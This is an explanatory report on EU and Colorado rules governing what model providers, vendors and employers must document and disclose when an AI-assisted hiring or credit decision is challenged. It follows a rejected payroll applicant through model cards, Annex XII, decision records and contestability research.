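# What deployers must know about an AI model to answer challenges from affected people

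## Who holds what information when a person challenges a decision

Employers, banks, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a benefit or a place in care. Most buy a product made for the task rather than build their own. That product often runs on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which is trained on broad data and which companies can build into many products. Someone who disputes a decision will normally go to the organisation that made it, but another company may hold some of the information needed to answer them, and some of that information may not exist.

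Two European Union laws give people affected by a decision some right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over the use of their personal data. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and counts hiring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. In a case like hiring, under both laws the person makes the request to the organisation that used the system, not to the company that built the model.

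### Four parties, and how one organisation can be several of them

The *model provider* develops a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The *system provider* (a "downstream provider" in the AI Act) builds a product for a particular task on top of that model. The *deployer*, such as an employer or a bank, uses the product in its own work. The *affected person* is the person the deployer makes a decision about.

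A company can have more than one of these roles. For example, a developer of language models may also sell a hiring product that runs on its own model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, puts the AI Office in sole charge of most products whose model comes from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office is the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. It supervises the deployer too only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's group. An ordinary employer that buys the product stays under its national authority, so a complaint about the employer and a complaint about the product can go to different regulators.

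A bank that builds its own recruitment system and hires with it is both system provider and deployer, and has the duties of both. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a partner bank's software developers and compliance staff on the legal questions that arise when a recruitment system contains someone else's language model.

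An employer may also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties for that use. The amended Article requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified, even in one sentence of its terms of use, that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer may then have to meet a provider's duties with only the information available to a customer.

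### A rejected application and six questions

For example, a person with a foreign diploma and an eighteen-month gap in employment applies for a payroll job. The employer screens applications with a vendor's software, which sends each one to a language model run by a third company. The application scores 41 out of 100, and the applicant receives a standard rejection the next morning.

Punzi and colleagues divide this kind of screening into five stages. In parsing, software extracts structured fields, such as job titles and dates, from the free text of the CV and the job description. Representation learning turns the extracted text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. In scoring, the software either measures how close the applicant's vector is to the job's, often by the cosine of the angle between them, or asks a language model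 for a recommendation. Short-listing ranks the applicants by score. In the last stage, a recruiter makes the final decision. A mistake or a choice at any stage can get the applicant rejected, and different companies control different stages.

| What the applicant asks | Who holds the answer |
|---|---|
| Was AI used? | The employer |
| Was my data right? | The employer has the CV as sent; the vendor's product has the fields it extracted |
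| Why was I rejected? | The employer has the criteria and the cut-off, the vendor has the scoring method and its instructions to the model, and the model provider has whatever anyone knows about the model's behaviour |
| Would a similar applicant have passed? | Nobody, until someone runs the comparison; the vendor is best placed to do it |
| Did a human check? | The employer |
| Who is responsible? | The law and the contracts between the companies settle this, and the applicant has not seen the contracts |

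An employer can easily say whether it used AI, but this is hard for an applicant to discover, and an applicant who does not know AI was used is unlikely to ask further questions about it. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system has played a part in a decision about them, but this duty does not apply until 2 December 2027.

The data extracted from a CV may be wrong even when the CV is right. Punzi and colleagues point out that parsing remains difficult because CVs differ so much in layout and phrasing. If the parser recorded a foreign diploma as a short course, the model scored the applicant on the wrong qualification. An employer that checks only its own copy of the CV will miss the error, which appears only in the extracted fields.

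The reason for the rejection is the hardest information to obtain. The European Commission's *AI Act* page uses hiring as an example of how people often cannot find out why an AI system did what it did, and so cannot easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Punzi and colleagues attribute the problem to the supply chain, where corporate secrecy hides closed models and even open ones are hard to inspect. As a result, the system provider lacks technical information, the deployer struggles to oversee the system, and the applicant bears the consequences. Their conclusions rest on legal and technical analysis, and they leave empirical evaluation to later work.

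To find out whether a similar applicant would have passed, someone has to change one detail of the application, such as the country of the diploma, and rerun it through the same product with the same instructions and model version. If the model provider has since replaced that version, the rerun tests a different system. Without anyone's help, the employer can make a cruder comparison between the applicant and the people it invited.

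Punzi and colleagues note that a vendor that builds a high-risk system must ensure that the system complies with the Act, even when another company supplies the model. The employer is responsible for the decision. From December 2027, the vendor and its suppliers must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Model providers must already give vendors the documentation listed in Annex XII of the Act. Neither requirement covers an employer that only buys the finished product.

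In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) call a system transparent to someone to the degree that the person's legitimate questions can be answered from its structure. They tried the idea on a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before connecting it to its own process. They give three reasons an answer can be missing: the information does not exist in the system, it is split between the provider and the deployer, or the person asking cannot reach it. If the employer has kept any record of the recruiter's work, the question about a human check can go unanswered only for the third reason, and a rule requiring the employer to disclose the record would fix that. The question of why the candidate was rejected can go unanswered for any of the three reasons, and a disclosure rule cannot produce information that never existed. Brännström and colleagues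 also insist that this question is about the whole process, including the competition, since 41 might have been enough with fewer applicants that week.

### One complaint, an incident, a lawsuit

The information the employer needs depends on the occasion. To answer a single complaint, the employer needs the decision record, which is whatever it and the vendor have kept about that application: the inputs, the score, the model version, the cut-off, and what the recruiter did. The employer needs this record within days or weeks, and most of it should be easy to retrieve.

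Now suppose that the model provider had updated its model a month earlier, and that the product has since marked down foreign diplomas at every employer that uses it. This is an incident, meaning a failure that harmed many people or could have. Each employer sees only a few odd rejections and no pattern. The vendor can compare results across its customers, and the model provider can compare them across every product that contains the model. An employer that hears of the fault still has to work out which of its own applicants were affected, and it can do so only if it recorded the model version for each decision. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that report does not by itself tell the employer which rejections to reopen.

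A liability claim comes later still. The applicant sues for lost earnings, perhaps two years on, and has to show what went wrong, that it caused the loss, and who was at fault. By then the model version used in the decision may no longer exist. The employer and the vendor had good reason to cooperate over the original complaint, but now they have reasons to blame each other and to disclose as little as they can.

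### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A deployer can explain how an outcome came about without justifying it, or showing why it was acceptable. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant for a payroll clerk job, "The model marked the application down for the gap in employment, and we invited only people who scored above 60." If true, this may be a complete explanation, but it does not establish whether the employer may hold such a gap against the applicant. If the applicant spent the eighteen-month gap on parental leave, the explanation comes close to an admission of discrimination.

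A decision can also have a good justification without an explanation of the score. For example, a recruiter might reread the application, find that the applicant lacks a qualification the advertisement required, and uphold the rejection on that ground. The applicant then has a reason to examine and dispute, though still nobody knows how the diploma affected the model's score. The danger is that a recruiter who looks for grounds to uphold a rejection will often find some, and those grounds may have played no part in the original decision.

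An explanation of the score draws on what the vendor and the model provider know. A justification for the decision has to come from the employer, which chose the criteria, set the cut-off and decided to rely on a score. Model documentation cannot provide this justification. An employer that answers "why was I rejected?" with a general account of how language models work has neither explained the score nor justified the decision.

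### What the applicant may ask for under EU law

The older right, in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, lets a person ask the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data (here the employer), whether it has used automated decision-making. If it has, the controller must give meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences for that person. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this is a genuine right to an explanation. Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An employer may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles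 the applicant to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

The word "solely" is the main limit. If the product sends a rejection to everyone who scores below 60, both Articles apply. If a recruiter weighed the score along with the rest of the file, the employer can argue that neither applies. Many real cases fall between these two, because the recruiter formally makes the final decision but follows the score in practice. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it, which suggests that Article 22 still applies to a rejection that a recruiter only nominally approves. Whatever the recruiter did, the rest of Article 15 entitles the applicant to a copy of the personal data the employer is processing, which is the most direct way to check whether the data was right.

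Article 86 of the AI Act extends to decisions in which a human took part. It entitles a person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

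Annex III includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the screening product should qualify as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 support this. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk even where a recruiter formally decides, if the tool's output heavily influences which candidates advance. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes the draft's exception for systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. Software that just reformats CVs might qualify for this exception, but a product that scores them would have difficulty qualifying.

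Article 86 does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the water supply, and EU or national law may add exceptions. It gives no right to human review or a new decision, sets no deadline, and creates no claim against the vendor or the model provider. It applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer federation, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR explanation does. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect for much the same reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems.

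How much an employer must tell the applicant is open to argument. BEUC wants the explanation to cover the specific data used, how the system used it and how it reached the outcome, in enough detail for the person to spot a breach of the Act and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It reasons that the Court has already interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR, and that the word should mean the same here. That is a fair argument about purpose, but the Court was ruling on a different law, and "role" and "main elements" can be read narrowly. An employer could claim to comply by replying that a language model scored every application, that a recruiter read those above 60, and that this one scored 41.

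### Whether applicants can use Article 86 before December 2027

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation kept that date but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives both dates. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The legislators did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

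An employer can raise two objections when an applicant invokes Article 86. The weaker one concerns classification. Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1, so the employer can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant can reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by the list in Annex III, which has not been postponed, and that the reasons for the delay have little to do with an employer's ability to explain its own decision.

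The stronger objection rests on Article 111(2), as the European Union amended it. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin to apply, the Regulation as a whole applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This covers every Annex III system in use before 2 December 2027. Read literally, the provision would leave Article 86 applicable but with no system to apply to before that date, and would keep it from applying to unchanged products even afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

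An applicant could answer that the recital on this grace period is about giving providers time and sparing them new certification, and that legislators who wanted to delay a right to an explanation would have listed it among the postponed provisions. The amending regulation does not expressly address the point. The literal wording favours the employer, so a person turned down in 2026 or 2027 would do better to start with the GDPR. An applicant whose recruiter actually weighed the score carefully is in the weakest position, because Article 22 does not cover that decision and Article 86, which would, may not yet help.

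## The view that standard model documentation is enough

A language model provider may have thousands of business customers, most of which will never speak to one of its engineers. Supporters of standard documentation accept this and want the provider to write one set of documents on what the model is for, what data went into it, where it fails and what customers may not do with it. Each system provider would get the same set and pass on the relevant parts with its own product.

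The case for standard documentation is mostly practical. The provider pays to produce it once and can share it with every customer at almost no extra cost. Answering customers individually would cost far more and often achieve little, since the provider doesn't know the job advertisement, the cut-off score or the instructions that the vendor's product sends with each CV. Common headings also let a vendor compare several models before choosing one, and let a regulator see which entries a provider left blank. Small customers gain the most. Punzi and colleagues observe that model providers have technical knowledge, evaluation resources and bargaining power that companies further down the chain typically cannot match. A large bank might negotiate for more than the standard documentation, but a ten-person software firm probably could not, so it depends on what the law guarantees to everyone.

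Supporters argue that good documentation lets the vendor test and describe its own product, and that a good description lets the employer use the product properly and answer for its own decisions. Their argument doesn't depend on the documents telling the payroll applicant why the score was 41.

### From model cards to legislation

The format comes from a research paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), which proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, stating its intended uses and test results. The paper recommended breaking down the results by group, such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people. Its worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments. Each model had one job, so its developer could test it on that job.

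A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks. Its provider can publish scores on general tests, but it cannot give an error rate for payroll screening unless it builds and tests a payroll screening product. The AI Act's version of the model card describes the model, its uses and its data, but omits the test results.

### What Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII require

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duty as it stood in July 2026. A model provider must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to system providers that intend to build the model into their products. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. These duties are subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business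 information.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven items. The right-hand column applies each of them to the vendor of the payroll screening product.

| What the model provider must state | What the vendor learns from it |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Whether the provider foresees use in recruitment |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider forbids that use |
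| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and how to obtain it |
| 1(d) How the model interacts with outside hardware or software, where applicable | How to connect it to the product |
| 1(e) Versions of relevant software, where applicable | Which software it needs |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | The model's general design and size |
| 1(g) Modality and format of inputs and outputs | Whether it accepts a scanned CV or only text |
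| 1(h) Licence | The terms of use |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to build with it |
| 2(b) Modality, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long application fits in one request |
| 2(c) Data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including type, provenance and curation | In broad terms, what sort of text shaped the model |

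This mostly helps engineers build the product and does little to help anyone defend a decision. Item 2(c) covers the provider's test data but not the model's test results. A provider could complete every row without disclosing how often the model misreads a CV or whether it marks down foreign diplomas. That also weakens the argument from comparability, because a vendor can use these files to compare the size of two models but not their error rates.

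Article 53 entitles system providers to the model's documentation, so an employer has a right to it under that article only if the employer builds its own screening tool on the model.

Many open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the European Commission says involve a small number of providers of the most advanced models. A vendor that builds on an exempt model can examine and test it freely, but may have to find out for itself what a non-exempt provider would have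 had to document.

### The fuller file that only authorities can request

Article 53(1)(a) requires a second, more detailed file, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The file covers how the provider trained and tested the model, and the evaluation results. According to Punzi and colleagues, it also includes a detailed specification of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. So a provider without an exemption must have test results on file, but it only has to show them to the AI Office and national authorities when they ask.

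The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models combines the two files in one template, the *Model Documentation Form*. A cross beside each item shows whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or system providers. There is no column for deployers. Signatories should give system providers their items without waiting for a request. Authorities get theirs only if the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose, and only what is strictly necessary for that purpose. Regulators may therefore not see the more informative file unless they already have a reason to ask for it.

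Someone who thinks standard documents are enough could defend this split. A regulator can examine commercially sensitive material without passing it to competitors, and a vendor does not need a full account of training to build a hiring product. But the defence is stronger for training methods than for test results, which a vendor could use directly.

### What the vendor must tell the employer

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must describe what the system can and cannot do, including its tested level of accuracy, and help the deployer interpret the output. Under a recital that Punzi and colleagues include in their toolkit, the instructions should also cover known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

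This partly answers the complaint about missing test results. How well the product ranks payroll applicants depends on the model, the parser, the vendor's instructions to the model and the scoring method. The vendor, unlike the model provider, can test the whole product. If those tests show that scores fall when a diploma comes from abroad, the instructions for use should warn the employer, regardless of what Annex XII omits.

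Confidentiality and timing weaken this link in practice. Article 53(7) puts documentation obtained under the Article, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules, so a careful vendor may summarise the model provider's file rather than forward it. The employer would then see only what the vendor chose to include. The law already requires the model provider to inform the vendor, but Article 13 is among the postponed duties and will not require the vendor to inform the employer until December 2027.

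Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the differences in what model providers, system providers and deployers know. If the screening product looked up foreign universities by itself as well as scoring the text of a CV, its behaviour would depend on searches that neither the model's documentation nor the product's instructions could list in advance.

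### How far the documents take a vendor

Punzi and colleagues worked out with their partner bank what a vendor needs to know. They broke down the Act's rules for high-risk systems and their technical documentation (Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV) into 94 requirements and 488 questions. One question is whether the vendor can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that a third-party component performs.

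They give examples of suitable evidence for seven of the questions. They list a model card from the model provider for only two of these, one about how the product computes its score and one about the limits of the data. Most of the other evidence comes from the vendor's own work, such as varying an applicant's profile and comparing the outputs, removing one attribute from a CV and rescoring it, or logging results and watching for changes. They list some further evidence only for open models, such as an analysis of which features of an application mattered most to the score.

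They therefore argue that the Act leaves a gap, because the vendor receives only high-level information, which trade-secret protection can reduce further. They believe the detail in Annex XI would help vendors take the measures the Act requires. They think the Code of Practice does not close the gap, because it largely repeats the division between the two annexes. A provider that does not sign the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means, which leaves it broad discretion over what to share. As a remedy, they propose the written agreement between vendor and supplier that Article 25(4) requires.

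They show convincingly that Annex XII covers too little, but less clearly that vendors need the information in Annex XI. They do not estimate how many of the 488 questions a vendor could answer with Annex XI but not with Annex XII. An account of how the provider trained the model also would not explain why one applicant scored 41. The vendor's own experiments with altered CVs look more useful for that than the documentation under either annex.

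The text of Article 53 also counts against this view, because it makes Annex XII a minimum and separately requires providers to give system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider that knows its model handles some languages badly, but doesn't disclose this because no item in the annex covers it, has arguably broken the law even if it has completed every item. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* supports this reading, since its signatories recognise that system providers need this understanding both to integrate a model and to fulfil their own obligations.

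It is unclear how much this duty adds, because the Article does not define a "good" understanding and the trade-secret proviso qualifies the duty as well as the list. It is also unclear whether the provider must explain the model's limitations in general or for the vendor's particular use. A vendor of hiring software could argue for the second reading, because the documentation must enable it to comply with the Act and its own duties include testing for accuracy and managing the risk of discrimination. That argument will be stronger after December 2027, when those duties begin to apply.

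### Colorado sends the documents to the deployer

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law. It covers decisions about employment, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with some exemptions. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. A score that determines which applications a recruiter reads would clearly count.

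The vendor that sells the screening product is a *developer* under the Act. It must give each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand:

- the intended uses of the system and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
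- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs to make its own disclosures to the people affected.

A developer that withholds any of this last group of information must tell the deployer so. It must also notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of updates likely to materially change the system's results. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them. Developers must keep records, including version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years. For three years after each decision, deployers must keep the records they need to show compliance, but the Act says only that these "may include" the version identifier. An employer sued two years after rejecting an applicant should therefore still have some records, but they may not identify which version scored the applicant.

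Like Annex XII, Colorado's list has no item for error rates. Its advantage is that the employer receives the documents and their content depends on what the employer must tell people. If the state requires fuller notices to applicants, developers must supply the additional information employers need to write them.

### Whether the maker of a general-purpose model is a developer

The Act does not specifically mention makers of general-purpose models, so whether one counts as a developer depends on how it sells the model. A company is a developer if it makes a covered decision system commercially available, or if it makes a component "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in such a system. A model provider would qualify if it advertised its model for CV screening or if its contract with the vendor named the hiring product.

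Under the Act, a company is not a developer if someone builds its component into a decision system without its actual knowledge, so a provider that sells general access to a model without knowing what the vendor built with it is not a developer. The Act also excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use. The case is harder when a provider knows recruiters use its model but has never designed, marketed or contracted it for that purpose. The provider cannot claim ignorance, but a regulator would still have to show that the model met the definition of a component.

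Another exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language, such as a chatbot. It applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in these decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) objects that this leaves providers uncertain, because a customer might independently configure a general assistant for hiring. It wants the rules to state that a general prohibition in the terms of service is enough, and that providers keep the exclusion when a customer does this.

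Even a model provider that counts as a developer may not owe the employer any documents. A developer must give information to deployers of a covered system "developed by the developer", and a company that made only a component can argue that the vendor developed the system. The disclosure duties also apply only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for this kind of decision. On the most natural reading, the vendor must always provide documentation, while the maker of the general-purpose model must do so only if it marketed or otherwise provided the model for such decisions, and perhaps not even then.

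Draft Colorado rules from August 2026 would help a little. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a "midstream developer" that builds a covered component into its own product to reasonably obtain the upstream developer's documentation and make it available to its customers. The draft's example is a company that sells an application built on other companies' large language models. The department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) states that the aim is for relevant documentation and information to flow between the parties. But the midstream developer only has to collect documents that the law requires someone to create, so there may be nothing to collect if the model provider does not count as a developer under the law.

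### What the employer must say within thirty days

Colorado employers must tell applicants before using a covered system that it will play a part in the decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. After rejecting an applicant, the employer has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights and offer a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The employer must provide these further details only to the extent that the developer gave it the necessary information, so a developer's poor documentation partly excuses the employer.

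The applicant can ask how to correct wrong personal data, and can have a person reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. That person must not simply defer to the system and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind its output. Standard documentation does not supply those factors for a CV scored by a language model, because they differ between applicants.

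The Act does not say that the employer must give reasons for the rejection. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would require the employer to state the principal reasons specifically, and to give the score if the decision relied on one. An employer that cannot accurately explain those reasons would be in breach. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a software developer that she missed a promotion because of six years of performance ratings and a technical test. That employer can point to separate, named inputs. The payroll employer has a CV and a score of 41, and would need to find out whether the diploma, the employment gap or something else lowered the score. The draft says that developers should include instructions, as appropriate, for determining the main factors behind an output, but it does not explain how a vendor could do this with another company's model.

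The department revised the draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that several provisions still went beyond the statute. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before 1 January. The duty to give reasons is therefore less certain than the duties in the Act.

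### The applicant's six questions under both systems

The EU column below covers only the documentation duties, not the separate rights to an explanation under the GDPR and Article 86.

| Question | EU documentation | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Not answered | Answered, by the notice before use and again after a rejection |
| Was my data right? | Not answered; the instructions may warn of inputs the product handles badly | Partly answered: the applicant can ask for data types and sources and correct errors |
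| Why was I rejected? | Not answered beyond the system's general limitations | The Act requires the system's role; the August draft adds the principal reasons |
| Would a similar applicant have passed? | Not answered | Not answered |
| Did a human check? | Not answered; the instructions cover how people can oversee the product | The August draft requires the role of any human reviewer |
| Who is responsible? | Identifies the vendor but not who was at fault | Names the developer on request; separate rules divide fault in discrimination cases |

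Colorado does better mainly because it requires a notice about each adverse decision. Much of the information in that notice comes from the employer's own files. Model documentation contributes the system's name and version, its limitations and perhaps some guidance on interpreting the score.

Colorado's right to correct data is also limited. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the parser recorded the diploma as a short course, the applicant can have that entry corrected, but the Act does not require the employer to correct the resulting score of 41. The applicant would also have to ask for a human review. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, entitle people to the specific output and an account of how the system used their information to produce it. They apply only where the business decides without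 meaningful human involvement, so they would not cover this case if a recruiter properly reviewed the file.

Neither system requires anyone to test whether a similar applicant would have passed. Colorado's August draft allows an employer to volunteer statistics, such as the five most common outputs and the share of people who received each. These could show the applicant how common a score of 41 was, but not what their score would have been with a local diploma.

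## The view that the record of each decision matters most

The payroll applicant wants to overturn one rejection, but model cards, instructions for use and lists of known limitations contain nothing about that person's application. Supporters of decision records want the employer to keep enough information to reconstruct the decision. They argue that this information gives the applicant more to dispute than an account of how the model works.

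*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information a person can use as a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke its decision. By that standard, information can be useful without explaining anything. The model's high uncertainty about this applicant does not explain the score, but it is a good argument for a second look. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contesting from *recourse*, which means advice on what to change, such as paying off a debt, to get a better result. Someone who contests a decision claims that it was wrong on the facts as they stood. One kind of evidence for this is an error in the data whose correction would change the outcome. If the parser recorded the diploma as a short course, the applicant needs to see that field, not the model's inner workings.

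*The explanation dialogues* (2025) takes the opposite position on the GDPR's right to contest, arguing that people must first understand how the model works and why it reached the decision. The right position depends on the complaint. An applicant can win a complaint about a misread diploma without knowing anything about the model. But if the parser read the diploma correctly and the applicant suspects that the model marks down foreign qualifications, they need to know something about the model to win.

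### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, took their approach from English administrative law, under which courts review public bodies. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, and a court generally reviews how they reached a decision rather than whether it was right. The court asks whether the official considered the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and actually made the decision instead of handing it to someone else. A reviewer can check most of these points for an automated decision from the inputs, the outputs and the choices people made in setting up the system, without understanding the model. Cobbe and colleagues want to apply this method of review to private companies without holding them to the legal standards for public bodies.

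They divide the process into four stages, each with its own records:

- *Commissioning* covers why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it assessed, and what it bought and on what terms.
- *Model building* covers data collection, pre-processing, training and testing.
- *Decision-making* covers how the organisation deployed the system, how people used it in each case, and what followed.
- *Investigation* covers audits and disclosures, including what the organisation released and to whom.

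The payroll employer controls the commissioning records but did not build the model, and it can get records of how the model was built only from its suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues therefore advise buyers to make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. They cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property in it.

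For a single complaint, the records of use matter most: inputs, outputs, what the recruiter saw on screen, timestamps, versions and anything unusual. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the manual. For example, a policy requiring recruiters to read every application doesn't show that one of them read the complainant's.

Cobbe and colleagues also warn against keeping everything, because a huge file can hide the important facts and puts the privacy of the people in it at risk. They say the information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever has to judge the decision. These criteria are sensible, but an employer could not build a form from them, and Cobbe and colleagues leave the format to later work.

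### What makes a record sufficient

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a test for an individual record. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to do four things:

- *explain* why the decision-maker assigned a status, such as "rejected";
- *bound* the status, meaning work out what anyone may rely on it for;
- *re-derive* the decision by applying the stated rule to the listed material;
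- *challenge* it.

The record must also be true. If nobody can repeat the decision, the record can still satisfy the third requirement by including that fact and the reason for it. This matters for language models because the same input can produce different outputs.

Brandes wants the decision-maker to write the record when it issues the decision. The idea comes from American administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. The same rule would help against a recruiter who rereads a rejected application looking for reasons to uphold the rejection.

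Brandes includes a question only if at least one of the four uses fails when a record leaves it unanswered. Ten questions meet this test. The last column of the table shows how many of 25 real statements of reasons answered each question in full.

| Question | Needed to | Full answers out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who was it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | 0 |
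| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | 25 |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | 7 |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | 25 |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | 0 |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge | 1 |
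| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat? | Re-derive | 0 |
| 10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | Challenge | 0 |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and to submit those statements to a public database. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit and Airbnb. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

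This is a small study by one author. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, with no independent coder. The results also depend on how specific an answer must be. Under a stricter reading, the three scores of 7 fall to 1. The zero for question 10 is partly due to the public database, which has no field for how to appeal. The Act requires platforms to explain that in the notice they send to the user. Brandes did not test whether people with a sufficient record contest decisions more successfully. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that a compulsory form produces specific answers.

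Automatic checks would help only a little. Brandes designed a record format, then took a record in that format and blanked every optional entry. The format's validator accepted it, although all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks caught the blanks, but when Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement, the false record passed every check. Only a log that the decision-maker did not write could expose the change. In the payroll case, the vendor's log of which applications the recruiter opened could be used to check the recruiter's notes.

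Brandes's best argument for records comes from another invented case, in which a system applies its rule for changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began to a change made before the trial started. A reader who has the rule and the dates can find the mistake without knowing anything about the system.

### A municipality's questions about a recruitment tool

Brännström and colleagues examined what people in different roles could find out about a real product, a tool that interviews candidates by chat and scores each answer separately. They interviewed the municipality's recruiters, hiring managers and technical staff, and the tool's provider, for more than ten hours. They then listed what each role legitimately needs to know and worked out whether the planned process could supply it. The table gives some of their verdicts on the old process, and on one where the tool's scores replace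 recruiters' and managers' first scores.

| Role and question | Old process | With the tool's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: how did the criteria affect my outcome? | Answerable through someone else | Partly, through someone else |
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Partly |
| HR manager: how did we reach this decision, according to the logs? | Blocked | Partly |
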